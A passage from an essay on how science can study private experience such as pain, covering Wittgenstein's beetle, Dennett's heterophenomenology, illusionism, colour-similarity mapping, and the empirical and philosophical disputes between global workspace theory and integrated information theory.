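Privacy also raises the question of how people can share a word for something that only one of them can observe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's description of a language whose words refer to "what only the speaker can know". Nobody else could ever find out what the words in such a language meant. A diary in a secret code would not be an example, because someone could crack the code.

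In *Philosophical Investigations*, Sec. 293, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box and calls whatever is in it a "beetle". People can look only into their own boxes. The boxes might contain different things, the things might keep changing, and a box might even be empty. If people could still use the word "beetle" with one another, it could not be the name of the thing in the box.

The same goes for "pain", if the word is only a label that each person attaches to something inside. But patients and doctors can talk about pain, so the word's meaning must depend partly on public things such as injuries, winces and requests for help. This fits Skinner's account of how a child learns the word "toothache" from parents who cannot feel the child's ache.

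But the example does not show that the boxes are empty. Wittgenstein concludes only that "the object drops out of consideration as irrelevant" if we treat words for sensations as names for private objects. A reader can take this as a reason to reject that view of language and still believe that pains exist. Merrill and Jaakko Hintikka even argue that Wittgenstein accepted private experiences, a reading that *Philosophical Investigations 293* discusses.

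The beetle also differs from a pain in having no effects. Swapping one beetle for another changes nothing that anyone says, whereas patients whose pain goes away usually stop asking for morphine. A strict instrumentalist would also need to show that there is no fact about what the boxes contain, but in the story there is one, because everyone can see what is in their own box.

### Treating reports as a text

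Dennett thinks scientists can keep to public evidence without leaving out anything about experience. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, explains the method, which he calls *heterophenomenology* because it studies experience as it seems to someone else:

1. *Record.* The researcher records what the person says, along with signals such as button presses.
2. *Interpret.* The researcher treats these sounds and signals as claims, questions and corrections. The sound "seven" becomes the claim that the pain is a seven.
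3. *Compile.* From the claims, the researcher draws up a catalogue of what the person believes about their own experience. This is like reading a novel, since a reader can say what happens in the story without asking whether it is true.
4. *Explain.* The researcher combines the catalogue with data about the person's brain and surroundings, and looks for a theory of why the person has these beliefs.

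In Dennett's method, heterophenomenology, people have complete authority over how things seem to them, but none over what is really happening inside them. Dennett admits that the method can be a little creepy. If someone ran into the laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would record that the person believed this and ask what it was like to believe it.

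Dennett argues that psychologists already work this way. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published an experiment in which people looked at pairs of line drawings and decided whether both showed the same object from different angles. Most said they did it by turning one object round in their minds. Shepard checked these reports against the time people took, which rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning an image at about 60 degrees a second. Other psychologists explained the timing differently, and the dispute went on for decades.

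Masked priming is a harder case. Researchers flash a word on a screen and cover it almost at once with a pattern, so that people sincerely say they saw no word. Yet when asked to complete "fri", those shown "cold" are more likely to write "frigid", and those shown "scared" are more likely to write "fright". People may never have consciously seen the word, or they may have seen it and immediately forgotten it. The catalogue lists no seen word in either case, and Dennett points out that the people themselves can't tell which explanation is right.

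Dennett thinks a good theory might later settle whether someone saw a masked word and then forgot it. Suppose that in every other situation, people could pick up a certain feature only if they were conscious of it. If they picked up that feature from a masked word, that would be a fairly good reason to think they had seen the word and forgotten it. This allows for a fact about experience that goes beyond what anyone reports at the time, so heterophenomenology does not require strict instrumentalism. But the theory would have to start from cases in which researchers already trusted people's reports of their experience.

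### Are the experiences data too?

Levine objects to Dennett that scientists should explain experiences themselves, not merely people's judgements about them. Dennett replies that if someone has experiences they don't believe they have, those experiences are as inaccessible to them as to everyone else, and so add no usable data. He adds that if someone believes in experiences they don't have, the belief is what needs explaining. He concludes that researchers should start from the beliefs in either case.

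This leaves out the ordinary case, in which someone believes that their hand hurts and it does. A theory could explain why they believe it without explaining why it hurts. The first half of the dilemma is also doubtful. A baby with a burn may have no beliefs about its experiences, but if it is in pain, a science of pain should cover that pain.

Chalmers thinks a science of consciousness has two kinds of data. *Third-person data* concern behaviour and brains, and *first-person data* concern what experiences are like. A full explanation of how music affects the ear, the brain and what listeners say would still leave out what it is like to hear it. Researchers collect first-person data by accepting people's reports, much as they accept a colleague's report of a measurement. Velmans's *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* compares Dennett's method with critical phenomenology, a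 less neutral alternative that accepts reports as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them.

Dennett challenged his critics to describe an experiment that their approach allows and his forbids. Chalmers conceded that there isn't one, because either of them can describe any result in his own terms. They disagree about when the work is finished. Dennett thinks researchers who have explained why people believe and say what they do have explained everything, unless a belief turns out to be true, in which case they must also explain the thing it is about. Chalmers thinks they also have to find principles that link brain processes with experiences.

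Those principles need not be an ontological reduction. Chalmers says that scientists can treat them as principles of correlation and stay neutral about whether experiences are physical. He hopes that researchers could one day use them to predict what an organism experiences from activity in its nervous system. This approach is close to methodological instrumentalism, except that scientists aim to predict experiences as well as reports.

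Bridewell and Isaac stay neutral in a stranger way. They want researchers to build computer models that reproduce more and more of what conscious people do, and to assume each time that the model is not conscious. Under that assumption, each success shows that the processes in the model are not enough for consciousness. Bridewell and Isaac adopt the assumption because it gives researchers a reason to keep improving their models, and they don't claim that it is true. But if one of the models did have experiences, researchers using this method would still count it as another failure to produce consciousness.

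### Explaining only the seeming

Illusionists think Chalmers's first-person data are not what they appear to be. In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares experience with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to allow for it, look for a known force that would explain it, or conclude that it was a trick and investigate how it worked.

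Frankish recommends the last approach for phenomenal properties such as the hurtfulness of pain. He replaces the hard problem with the *illusion problem*, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties. On his account, the burned hand puts the brain into a complicated state with many effects on attention, mood and action. When people introspect, they detect this state but miss most of the detail, so they represent it as one simple feeling.

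Many physicalists accept a weaker view, that the feeling is real but introspection misleads people about its nature, perhaps by making it seem non-physical. Frankish denies that the state has any felt quality at all. One of his illustrations, from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, is an object that looks like an awkward construction from most directions but, from one particular angle, looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions. Similarly, a brain state that looks unremarkable to a neuroscientist might seem to its owner to have an impossible property.

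The philosopher Philip Goff replies in *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* that illusionists have given no good reason to distrust introspection so completely. Scientific findings may leave out phenomenal properties without ruling them out. Both introspection and the senses make mistakes, but if people may believe in tables because they seem to see them, they may also believe in pain because they seem to feel it.

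Frankish notes that we can check what we see by moving closer or using an instrument, but we have no second vantage point on our own feelings. Goff accepts this and calls it unfortunate, but sees no reason to infer that introspection has no value as evidence.

An illusionist could make a stronger reply by contrasting phenomenal properties with tables. Our best explanation of why people see tables includes tables. If scientists could fully explain why people believe in phenomenal properties without mentioning such properties, the belief would no longer be good evidence that they exist, just as spectators' belief in psychokinesis is poor evidence for it once someone has explained the trick. Such an explanation would weaken Goff's case, but nobody has one yet, and Frankish presents illusionism as a research programme more than a finished theory.

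Balog (2023) thinks, in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, that no explanation of this kind could succeed. On this view, an experience is exactly as it appears, so a hand that seems to hurt does hurt, whereas a straight stick can look bent in water. Illusionists answer that "seeming to hurt" means only that the brain represents a hurt, which needn't involve any feeling. Balog then asks how people could have come to think of so many specific feelings if none had ever existed. We can form the idea of a unicorn by combining the ideas of a horse and a horn, but the idea of hurting does not appear to have parts.

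Frankish's position is consistent, and it would make ontological reduction much easier, because scientists would have only public effects to explain. But it implies that when someone burns their hand, nothing about their state has the quality they want to be rid of, and the main argument for this is that such a quality is hard to fit into physics. It seems more reasonable to suspect that our understanding of physics or of pain is incomplete.

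### Making a map of colour experience

Researchers can use thousands of comparisons to learn how experiences relate to one another, although a single report reveals little about what an experience is like. They show people two colours and ask how different they look. With 93 colours there are 4,278 possible pairs. Researchers can treat the ratings as distances and draw a map with similar colours close together and dissimilar ones far apart, so that red is nearer to pink than to blue. The task needs little vocabulary, and Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) used a task of this kind with young children as well as adults in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task*.

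The obvious way to compare two maps is to match one person's red with another's and check whether the distances agree, which assumes that the same tomato gives both people the same experience. The workshop paper *Is my "red" your "red"?* points out that this rules out from the start the possibility that one person's red is another's blue.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, avoided this assumption by not giving the computer the colour labels. They used similarity ratings of 93 colours from people with typical colour vision and people with colour blindness. The computer had to match the points in one map to those in the other using only the distances within each map.

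For example, suppose Ann rates the difference between red and pink as 2, between pink and blue as 5, and between red and blue as 6. Ben has rated the same three colours, but his are labelled only A, B and C. His distances are 2 between A and C, 5 between B and C, and 6 between A and B. All the distances agree only if A is red, B is blue and C is pink. Swapping A and B would make two of the three distances wrong by 3.

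For larger maps, the computer looks for the matching with the smallest total error. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* gives the quantity it has to minimise:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in one map, and D′ₖₗ is the distance between colours k and l in the other. Γᵢₖ measures how strongly the computer matches i with k, and Γⱼₗ how strongly it matches j with l. A matching adds to the total whenever it pairs two colours that are close in one map with two that are far apart in the other. The search can end with a poor matching, so researchers run it hundreds of times and keep the best result.

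Kawakita and colleagues found that the computer could align the maps of people with typical colour vision without any labels. Maps from typical and colour-blind people did not align in this way, which suggests that the two groups' colour experiences have different structures. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compares 93-colour maps from the same two kinds of group, and reports that the computer matched only 7 of the 93 colours correctly (7.53 per cent). Random matching would get one right on average.

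Yet when researchers matched the two maps by their labels, their distances had a correlation of 0.57. So people with typical colour vision and colour-blind people agree to a fair extent about which colours look alike, and the older method could have missed how much their maps differ. The researchers attribute the failed alignment to subtle structural differences due to red-green colour blindness.

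These maps average many people's ratings, so they show what is typical of a group and could hide a few people with unusual colour experiences. They also assume that ratings reflect experiences, which the beetle and the publicity argument both give reasons to doubt. But comparisons seem to capture more than descriptions. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* reports that maps based on looking at materials matched maps based on describing them in broad categories, but not item by item.

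### What an inverted spectrum would change

In Kim's example of swapped colours, tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, though both call tomatoes red. Philosophers call this an inverted spectrum, and John Locke described an early version. If the two people's colour maps were perfectly symmetrical, no comparison could reveal the swap. If Ann and Ben had each rated both red and pink as 6 away from blue in the small example, the computer could have exchanged red and pink without getting any distance wrong.

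But the real colour map is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so most people find it more like white. Someone whose experiences of yellow and blue were swapped would find vivid blue more like white, and their ratings would reveal the swap. A darkened yellow also turns brownish or olive, whereas a darkened blue still looks blue. Irregularities like these make it hard to swap two colours without disturbing their relations to the rest. They also let a computer align two maps without labels.

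So the study by Kawakita and colleagues is good evidence against simple swaps, at least as a common condition, but much weaker evidence against a difference in every quality. Another person might have qualities you have never experienced in place of all of yours, arranged in exactly the same pattern. Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, points out that two people who saw red differently might also see every other colour differently, while the overall structure stayed the same.

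Allen also notes that large language models can produce colour maps that match those of typical people, but it does not follow that the models have colour experiences. A map of ratings is therefore not enough to show that the rater has experiences, though we already have other reasons to think that humans do.

### Are the relations all there is?

Structuralists about experience reject the worry about a wholesale change because they think an experience's relations to other experiences make it the experience it is. An experience of red is just one that is similar to the experience of pink, less similar to the experience of blue, and so on for all its other relations. On this view, if two people's experiences had exactly the same relations, there would be no further question of whether their reds were the same.

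Allen divides the hypothesis behind the colour research into two claims: that people with the same structure have the same experiences, and that people with different structures have different ones. The second claim is fairly safe, because if two colours look alike to one person and quite unlike to another, the two people must experience at least one of the colours differently. So the research can support the conclusion that colour-blind people have different experiences from typical people without settling anything about structuralism. The conclusion that typical people have the same experiences as each other depends on the first claim, which is more doubtful.

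Structuralism would support the case for ontological reduction, because anyone can understand a pattern of relations, including someone who has never seen a colour, and neuroscientists can look for the same pattern in the brain. It would also help explain why reports work as evidence, because people are best at reporting how their experiences compare.

The usual reply is that something must stand in the relations. A family tree with the names removed shows that someone had two children and four grandchildren, but not who these people were. Goff makes a similar point about physical science, which describes things by what they do. Physicists describe mass by gravitational attraction and resistance to acceleration. Goff thinks it is at least coherent to suppose that a brain state has a further nature underlying what it does, and that this nature is a feeling such as hunger. This view is called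 Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell.

Structuralists can agree that something stands in the relations but deny that it matters what that thing is. In chess, a bottle cap can replace a lost bishop, because anything that moves as a bishop does can serve as one. Goff's argument does not rule this out, since whatever stands in the relations might have no felt quality of its own. But people seem to know more about their experiences than how they compare with one another. Someone looking at a tomato is aware of how it looks, not only that it looks more like a cherry than a lemon.

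Pain makes structuralism harder to believe. Suppose a patient rates how similar many burns feel, two at a time, and the ratings place the burns at even distances along a line from mild to severe. Reversing the line would leave the distances unchanged, so the ratings alone would not show which end hurt more. Researchers could find out by seeing which burns the patient tried hardest to avoid. But if structuralists add avoidance, complaint and the other effects of pain to the map, they are defining pain by its causal role, and they face Kim's objection that an itch might have the same role and still not hurt.

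## What theories of consciousness claim and what experiments test

One neuroscientific theory, integrated information theory, does for experience in general what structuralists do for colour: it says that an experience is a certain structure. Its best-known rival, global workspace theory, says what conscious states do. Researchers call both of these "theories of consciousness", but a theory with that name might make any of three claims about the burned hand:

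- *A correlation.* Whenever a hand hurts like this, a certain kind of brain activity occurs.
- *A mechanism.* A certain process makes the burn conscious, and the theory describes how the process works.
- *An identity.* The pain is a certain physical process or structure.

Evidence for the correlation alone does not favour the identity, since many dualists expect the correlation too.

### Global workspace theory: consciousness as broadcasting

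The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues turned it into a theory about the brain. Many specialised processes run in the brain at once without our noticing them. While someone cooks, one process might track the edge of the stove while another keeps the person upright. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a network of limited capacity that broadcasts it to all the other processes. The person can then talk about it, remember it and plan around it.

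Dehaene's version places much of this network in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. It predicts that activity there rises suddenly when something becomes conscious, an event called ignition. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) cites evidence from the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items often miss a second target that comes soon after the first. People tend either to see the second target or to miss it completely.

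On this theory, the pain of the burn is conscious because the brain broadcasts information about it, which also lets the person say "seven" and reach for the cold tap. This is a claim about function, so it could apply to an octopus whose brain broadcasts information by other means. But Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that explaining how information becomes available to a person doesn't directly explain what having it feels like. A functionalist can answer that being in pain is just having the right kind of information broadcast in this way. The theory then also makes an identity claim, and faces Kim's objection that a state could have the causal role of pain without hurting.

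### Integrated information theory: an experience as a causal structure

Giulio Tononi, who first published integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004, starts from experience and works towards the brain. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) summarises the current version, which begins with six properties that every experience supposedly has: it exists, it exists for itself rather than for an observer, it is this experience and not another, it is a single whole, it has definite limits, and it has parts that are related to one another. The next step is to look for a physical system whose causes and effects have matching properties.

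Two switches give a simplified picture of what it means for a system to be a single whole. Suppose that at each step, switch A copies the state of switch B, and B copies A. If A is now on and B is off, then A will next be off and B on. Knowing the present state of both switches therefore singles out one of four possible next states, which is two bits of information. But A's next state can't be predicted from A's present state alone, because it depends on B, just as B's next state depends on A. So the pair carries two bits of information about its own future that the separate switches do not.

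If each switch copied itself instead, the pair would still carry two bits, but each switch would supply one, so separating the switches would lose no information. The theory's formula is more complicated because it also covers the system's past and every way of dividing it into parts.

To apply the theory to a brain, a researcher would in principle take three steps:

1. Find the set of units that is more integrated, in roughly this sense, than any other set that overlaps it.
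2. Work out everything that the parts of this set cause and are caused by, alone and in combination. The result is a web of causes and effects called a Φ-structure (Φ is the Greek letter phi).
3. Identify the experience with that structure. The total, Φ, gives the amount of consciousness, and the arrangement gives its quality.

The theory is meant to account for everything about an experience. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) states that "all quality is structure". The theorists have worked out accounts of how space looks and how time seems to flow, the latter based on a chain of units with one-way connections, but they have no such account of how a burn hurts.

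This identity differs from the one between water and H₂O, in which H₂O is usually taken to show what water really is. Hendren (2026), in *The consciousness-first commitment of integrated information theory*, denies that a Φ-structure shows what an experience really is, because the person having the experience already knows that. The structure is "a new view on it" from outside. Hendren is answering Camilo Signorelli and colleagues, who complain that this reverses every well-known identity in science, where the more basic thing explains the less basic one.

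Hendren has a point, because if two things are identical, neither can be more real than the other. But this makes the theory an unusual kind of ontological reduction, since it doesn't treat the physical side as more basic. It is also harder to see how the structure explains the hurt. Someone who learned all about the structure would have a second description of the pain, but could still wonder why both fit the same thing.

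Barrett and colleagues separate a strong version of IIT from a weak one, a distinction they take from Pedro Mediano and others. The strong version identifies experiences with Φ-structures everywhere in the universe. Researchers using the weak version look only for *explanatory correlates*, features of brain activity that help make sense of features of experience. For example, because every experience is a unified whole and one of a vast number of possible experiences, they might look for brain activity that is both unified and highly varied.

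The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau have likewise warned against confusing strong and weak versions of a theory of consciousness. The warning applies to IIT because much of the evidence people cite for it, such as the finding that the brain's response to stimulation is less complex in deep sleep, supports the weak version just as well as the strong one.

### The Cogitate experiment

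Experiments on consciousness have often supported whichever theory the researchers already favoured. The Cogitate Consortium tried to prevent this with an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of two theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 256 people. The researchers used fMRI with 120 of them and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who had electrodes inside their skulls.

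Participants watched faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to spot a few targets, so the researchers could also study how the brain responded to pictures that didn't matter to the task.

| What the researchers examined | Workspace theory's prediction | IIT's prediction | What they found |
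|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what someone sees | The prefrontal cortex carries this information | The back of the brain carries it, and adding prefrontal data doesn't help | Both regions distinguished faces from objects. Only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned, and adding prefrontal data didn't help |
| How the brain keeps a picture in mind | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responded at the start but not at the end. Some activity at the back lasted, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second |
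| Which areas work in step | Prefrontal and object-recognition areas do so briefly | Early visual and object-recognition areas do so throughout | The planned measure supported neither theory. Another measure found brief links of both kinds |

The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing response when a face disappeared. The person's experience clearly changes at that moment, so the workspace should have updated, yet none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses. The method detected that pattern in visual areas, so it wasn't simply too weak.

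IIT's most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. This result is less certain because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas the prediction concerned. IIT passed the agreed test for lasting activity, but only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that tracked how long a picture stayed on the screen.

### Did the experiment test the identity?

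Ferrante and colleagues say the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly, so they tested where and when each theory expects the relevant activity. They didn't calculate Φ for anyone's brain. To predict synchrony from the identity, the theorists had to assume that the Φ-structure is at the back of the brain and that synchrony there would reveal it. When the prediction failed, they could give up one of these assumptions and keep the identity.

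The failure still matters. Liad Mudrik, one of the collaboration's leaders, said in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that "we managed to falsify one of its predictions". If theorists had to replace their assumptions after every experiment, people would have good reason to lose confidence in the identity. But we would have learned less from a success, because even a perfect neural correlate would not have settled whether the identity holds.

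The experiment also showed people only pictures they could see clearly, so it tested how brain activity varies with the content of an experience and could not show what distinguishes a brain that has experiences from one that has none. Other theories make some of the same failed predictions, and Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that an experiment like this counts against a class of predictions more than against a single theory.

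More precise recordings may help. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to test the two theories in mice and non-human primates. But animals can't describe what they see, so researchers will have to infer more from behaviour.

### Two networks that give the same answers

Another objection to IIT, the *unfolding argument*, doesn't depend on brain recordings. Adrien Doerig and colleagues published it in 2019. It concerns recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back to units they have already passed through, and feedforward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction.

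Suppose two units, A and B, send signals to each other for three steps and then produce an answer. An engineer could replace them with three pairs of units, one for each step. The first pair does what A and B did at step one and passes the results to the second pair, and so on. The new network has no loops, but it gives the same answer as the original for every input. According to IIT, a recurrent network like the original can be conscious, whereas a feedforward network like the replacement has a Φ of zero and experiences nothing.

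The same method works for much larger networks, as long as they run for a limited time. So if a recurrent network could say "seven" whenever someone burned it, a feedforward network could too. Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment based on what the networks say or do could support IIT's claim that only the recurrent one feels anything. They conclude that theories of this kind are either false or outside science.

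Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the argument to most theories of consciousness. They call the data from one trial *o*. Part of this, *o*ᵣ, is the report, and another part, *o*ᵢ, describes what is happening inside the system, as a brain scan does. They then define two operations:

- inf(*o*) is the experience that researchers infer from the report.
- pred(*o*) is the set of experiences that the theory allows, given the internal data.

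A trial counts against the theory if inf(*o*) is not in pred(*o*). If the person rates their pain 7 and the theory predicts a pain between 6 and 8, the trial does not count against the theory. If the theory predicts no pain, either the theory or the inference from the report is wrong.

Kleiner and Hoel make two assumptions. One is that the theory is *minimally informative*, which means that for any internal data there are other possible data from which it would make an incompatible prediction. The other is that reports and internal data are *independent*, so the internal data could change in any way while the report stayed the same. Their argument then runs as follows:

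1. A person says 7, and the theory correctly predicts a pain of 7 from the scan.
2. Since the theory is minimally informative, some other internal data would lead it to predict something incompatible, such as no pain.
3. Since reports and internal data are independent, there could be a system that had those other data and still said 7.
4. Researchers who rely only on reports would infer a pain of 7 in both systems.
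5. Therefore, the theory's prediction conflicts with the inference in at least one of them.

The same reasoning applies to every possible report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that either the theory is already false or researchers' inferences from reports are always wrong.

A theorist might try to avoid this problem by making consciousness depend entirely on what people can report, but then no experiment could test the theory. Kleiner and Hoel call the two kinds of data *strictly dependent* if some function *f* determines the internal data from the report, so that *o*ᵢ = *f*(*o*ᵣ). For example, a theory might define pain as a readiness to report pain. Such a theory could never conflict with a report unless it was false from the start.

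Kleiner and Hoel suggest that global workspace theory may have this problem. That seems hasty, at least for the version that Ferrante and colleagues tested. That version predicted a prefrontal response when a picture disappeared. The response didn't occur, although nothing in people's reports gave reason to expect its absence.

Real brains may also fall between the two extremes, so that a brain change large enough to remove someone's pain would usually, but not always, change what they said about it. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, argues that for a broad class of functionalist theories, no system of the kind described in step 3 exists. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) takes the opposite view, using the shortest program that gives the same outputs as the original. If a theory's predictions differ between the two programs, they conflict with the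 reports. If they never differ, the theory's predictions don't depend on the details of the original program.

### Are reports the only evidence?

All these arguments assume that the same report is equally good evidence of experience whatever produced it. Supporters of IIT reject this. Ellia and colleagues think it puts the report before the experience, and Hendren says each of us knows at least one experience without a report. On this view, theorists should first check whether IIT accounts for experiences people can examine in themselves, such as how space looks. If it does, they can use it to judge systems whose reports they have less reason to trust.

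This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the theory is already false. A recording of someone saying "my hand hurts" is not evidence that the loudspeaker is in pain. Block's conversation machine could say everything a person with a burn says, but few people would conclude that it is in pain. An inference from a report could therefore be right about a person and wrong about an unfolded network, so Kleiner and Hoel's conclusion that researchers must always be wrong does not follow.

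Kleiner and Hoel object that restricting the evidence to humans would mean ignoring an octopus that behaved as if it were in pain. But researchers could trust different systems to different degrees. They could give some weight to the octopus, because its nervous system evolved to deal with injuries, and less to a network that an engineer built to copy someone else's answers. Kleiner and Hoel also suspect that the problem arises within human brains, since researchers might change the internal data by stimulating the brain while the person's report stayed the same. That would be a better test, because nobody could dismiss the report as coming from the wrong kind of system.

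They also try to show why physics doesn't face the same difficulty. Someone testing a theory of temperature can measure the molecules' motion and separately use a thermometer. With consciousness, the person's physical state determines both the scan and the report, so researchers have no separate access to the experience.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because the motion of the molecules also determines what the thermometer shows. Physicists have a well-tested account of how thermometers work, and many kinds of thermometer to compare. If pain is a brain state, a report of pain might likewise be a reading of that state. But researchers have to establish that pain is a brain state before they can use this identity to explain why reports are trustworthy.

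So supporters of IIT can defend their theory from immediate refutation, but their only basis for claiming that the unfolded network feels nothing is the theory itself. Someone who thought that loops made no difference could accept all the same evidence from humans and conclude that the network does feel something. Methodological instrumentalists who study pain in humans can leave that disagreement unresolved.

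### The dispute over "pseudoscience"

In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, they wrote that the label should apply until the theory "as a whole" was testable, not just parts it shares with other theories. Yet Nautilus reports that nearly half of those surveyed at the field's main conference considered the theory definitely or probably promising.

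*Nature Neuroscience* published a fuller exchange in 2025. In *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle. They say its supposedly irrefutable starting points have changed over the years and do not lead to a single formula for Φ. Nobody could calculate Φ for a human brain, because that would mean considering every part at every scale of space and time. They also object that IIT ascribes consciousness to simple grids of logic gates even when the gates are inactive. They compare this to saying the grids have souls, because the consciousness would have no observable effects.

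Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) reply in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that their theory starts from something subjective but accounts for it in "objective, testable terms". They think the accusation reveals a crisis in the rival view that consciousness is performing the right computations. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examine the accusation critically and try to draw positive lessons from the dispute for a field that became respectable only about three decades ago.

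Barrett and colleagues, who include Seth, are more sympathetic to IIT than its accusers, but they find an even more basic problem with Φ. Its formula works only if a system's present state alone determines the probabilities of its next state. In the usual models of brain activity, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula gives no answer. Researchers who say they have approximated Φ in a brain have measured a different quantity that they hope varies with consciousness. Barrett and colleagues don't know whether anyone can repair the formula.

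They are less worried about the grids. An inactive grid could have an enormous Φ, but it would experience only empty space, with no sense of time passing. This makes the consequence less extravagant, but it doesn't answer Klincewicz and colleagues' complaint, because nobody could observe whether the grid had even that experience.

Klincewicz and colleagues are right that findings about complexity in sleeping brains do not confirm the identity. But their standard would also exclude the claim that pain is just broadcast information, since experiments can't distinguish this from a law linking broadcasting to pain. Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's, told Scientific American that people could make the same complaint about other theories of consciousness. IIT is more accurately described as a combination of some testable claims about brains and a philosophical claim about what experiences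 are than as "pseudoscience". The unsolved problem with Φ is a better reason than that label to doubt the strong version.

### Leaving the identity question aside

Given these difficulties, some researchers want to stop arguing about what consciousness is. Seth has proposed that scientists work on what he calls the "real problem", which is to explain, predict and control the properties of experience in terms of processes in the brain and body. For example, scientists might ask why a burn feels located in the hand, or why fear makes it feel worse. The explanatory correlates of weak IIT suit this programme. Seth's programme is close to methodological instrumentalism, but it aims to explain experiences and not only reports.

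Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, makes a more limited proposal. Yang thinks one system in the brain handles continuously varying signals, such as shades of colour, while another handles separate symbols, such as "red" and "orange". Something becomes available to consciousness when the brain translates it from signals into symbols, and a reverse process connects the symbols to perception and action again. Yang predicts a measurable change in which patterns of brain activity that had differed by small degrees collapse into a few categories.

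One difficulty is that people seem to be conscious of differences they have no words for. Participants in Kawakita and colleagues' study, for example, could judge fine degrees of similarity between colours. The reverse process might account for this, but then the collapse into categories would be only part of what makes a colour conscious.

Yang attributes the inconclusive outcome of the Cogitate experiment to the theories disagreeing about what consciousness is rather than what it does. This seems only partly right. The failed predictions were about where and when brain activity would occur, and they left room for argument because they didn't follow from either theory's core claims. A theory about computation could have the same problem if its supporters were free to change their minds about which brain areas did the computing.

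Yang supports the proposal with two examples from the history of science. Newton gave a law for gravity without saying what gravity was. An astronomer can still use the law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², to calculate the force between two masses, which falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. Early geneticists likewise studied genes as units of heredity before anyone knew what they were made of.

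These examples show that scientists can make great progress while leaving such a question open, but not that they should leave it open for good. Einstein's theory, which describes gravity as the curvature of space and time, correctly predicted a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's had not. Biologists discovered that genes are made of DNA, which helped them explain how cells copy genes and why copying errors cause disease. In both cases, a better account of what the thing was also led to better predictions.

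The gene is a less helpful precedent for pain than for Yang's narrower subject, the availability of information. Geneticists had identified genes by what they did, so once they found that DNA did it, they had no reason to ask whether DNA was really the gene. In the same way, a neuroscientist might find the process that makes a burn available for report. But people also identify pain by how it feels, so the explanatory gap would apparently remain. Yang doesn't claim otherwise, and says that questions about experience remain meaningful.

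*From Museum to Workshop* defends a broader version of this policy. It argues that the field rewards elaborate explanations of consciousness when it should reward models that solve practical problems. It says scientists can stay neutral about whether part of consciousness is beyond their reach, and can use several theories that disagree about what exists, as engineers use both Newton's mechanics and relativity. But nobody can yet show when workspace theory should give the right answer and when IIT should, whereas physicists can show why Newton's equations work well at low speeds and in weak gravity.

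Researchers with practical aims also have to define what counts as solving a problem. If the goal were only to stop people from reporting pain, a drug that stopped the reports but not the pain would be a success. Patients want the pain itself to stop. Researchers can pursue that goal without settling what pain is, but they can't state it without mentioning private experience.

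## When no report can be had

Some patients cannot say whether their pain has stopped. Suppose a woman has a burned hand and a severe brain injury. She opens her eyes, sleeps and wakes, but does not speak or follow instructions. She grimaces when a nurse changes the dressing on her hand, and many doctors would regard the grimace as a reflex.

Her doctors could scan her brain and apply the pain signature that Wager and colleagues fitted to the ratings of healthy volunteers. But if it predicted a rating of 7, she could not confirm or correct it. If it predicted no pain, her injured brain might still be producing pain in a way the signature misses.

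Doctors diagnose a vegetative state, now often called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in patients who are awake at times but show no awareness of their surroundings. Patients in a minimally conscious state show a little awareness, for example by following a moving object with their eyes. In 1994 a task force of medical societies declared vegetative patients "unaware and insensate", as Hawkins (2026) recalls in *Can she hear me?*. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen was less confident. He told Scientific American that the vegetative state is "a diagnosis made on lack of evidence" (*Brain scan allows unconscious patient to communicate*).

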